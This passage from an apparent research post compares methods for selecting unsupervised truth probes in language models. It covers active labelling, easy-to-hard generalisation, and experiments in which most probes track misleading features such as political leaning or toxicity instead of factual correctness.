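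Real candidates don't divide so neatly, but choosing which examples to label can still greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues trained two classifiers on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so a classifier could predict the training labels from either half of the image. The method pushed the two classifiers to give independent answers on new images with mixed pairings, and one of them learned to use the vehicle. One label on an image where the classifiers disagreed was enough to identify that classifier, while labelling randomly chosen images worked with 32 labels. Recursive CCS only makes its probes perpendicular, so it may produce fewer useful disagreements.

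*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate version on 26 tasks with images or text. The method first treats the candidates' combined vote as a provisional answer to each question. An expert then labels one question at a time, each chosen because its label is predicted to be the most informative about which candidate is best. The method found a candidate within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on more than half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on more than 80%. If most candidate truth probes tracked human opinion, the method would start out biased against a probe for the model's beliefs.

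Both methods also need someone who can answer whichever question they select. Suppose one probe tracks what the model believes and another tracks what people would say. The two probes disagree only where the model's view differs from the human one, so choosing disputed questions selects the cases that people are least able to judge. For example, people may not know whether a long and difficult proof is correct, or may confidently give the answer that favours the human-opinion probe.

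Some disputed questions have trustworthy answers. Researchers can check forecasts once the events have happened, and experts know many facts that most people get wrong. Expert answers can rule out a probe that tracks popular opinion, but not one that tracks expert opinion.

### Using labels from easy questions

A researcher could instead label only questions that people can answer and hope that the chosen probe also works on harder ones. The bounds above don't cover this case, because they assume that the labelled questions are a random sample of the questions that matter. Labelling more easy questions can't fix this. Lee and colleagues describe a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could be recognising either the animal or the background, and a researcher could find out which by testing it on a picture of a cow in the desert, but not by adding more pictures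 of the same kind.

Easy labels can still rule out some candidates. A probe for political leaning should do no better than chance at judging which of two numbers is larger. But easy labels would not rule out a probe for human opinion, which would be almost perfect at this task because people get such questions right.

A probe that does well on easy questions may also fail on hard ones for other reasons. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for example, probes generalised much less well to statements that took a few more steps to check. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when training language models themselves. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, they ranked the questions in six datasets by how well thousands of models had answered them, and found that training on only easy or only hard questions did not bring consistent improvements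 across the full range of difficulty. These results are only indirect evidence about selection, because choosing among existing probes requires less information from the easy labels than training does.

### A test with misleading features

The most direct evidence comes from a team that included Roger. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether label-free methods find the truth when another feature is easier for them to find, and whether labels from an easy task help. They used Llama 3.1 8B, without any training beyond text prediction, on three datasets:

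- **GSM8K** contains school mathematics problems. The model saw a correct and an incorrect solution and had to judge which was better. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had given the answer found in one of the solutions, chosen at random. Other versions changed the punctuation or tense of one solution.
- **LIAR** contains political statements from a fact-checking website, with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. The two kinds of label were uncorrelated.
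- **Civil Comments** contains comments from a news site, with labels for toxicity and sexual explicitness among other features.

Canavan and colleagues compared CCS, the first PCA direction and several ways of prompting the model. They also trained one probe only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and another to minimize a weighted sum of the supervised loss on those statements and the CCS loss on the harder questions.

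Their ensembles came closer to selecting from a set of candidates. Each one combined the scores of 128 or 256 probes, which were either PCA directions or random directions. One version used no labels for the weights. It added the probes one by one, reversing any probe that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half of the examples. The other version set the weights by each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons:

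weight ∝ exp((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

This weighting favours the better probes but doesn't select just one. If one of 128 probes had an AUROC of 0.99 and all the others 0.5, the good probe would get only about half of the total weight. The formula also gives every probe a positive weight, so it can't reverse a probe that has the wrong sign. Unless the signs are fixed beforehand, a probe that would be very accurate if reversed gets almost no weight.

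On GSM8K, the professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Altering the punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by at most 5 points, and altering the tense by at most 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. Cluster-Norm, the normalisation that Laurito and colleagues designed for such distractions, did not noticeably help CCS or PCA.

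On LIAR, the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, but the answers from almost every method matched political leaning better than factual correctness. This was true even of the probe trained on number comparisons, which have nothing to do with politics. Only the ensembles of PCA directions avoided the problem. The paper credits these ensembles as a group, including those not weighted by easy labels, so the labels may not have made the difference.

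The success did not carry over to Civil Comments. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the PCA ensembles and all the other probes matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. The one exception was a prompting method that repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as examples.

Easy labels were more useful in a test on detecting malicious computer commands. When 99% or all of the unlabelled training examples were safe, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. On the 8B model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach with a balanced training set.

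Canavan and colleagues also tested how confident the methods were on questions without a right answer, which bears on Burns's suggestion that confidence could help identify a model's own beliefs without labels. They mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments and measured how much of the variation in truth scores came from the mathematics. The share would be 50% if both kinds of question had the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% if the value judgments all scored near the middle. It stayed below 60% for every method that did not use labels from the task itself, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a companion post, reports that one prompting method rated every politically liberal answer as correct. High confidence is therefore a doubtful sign that a probe has found something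 the model knows.

None of these tests used directions from recursive CCS, and the ensembles combined their candidates instead of choosing one. Canavan and colleagues also used labels to set each label-free probe's sign and chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems, which is help that a real search would lack.
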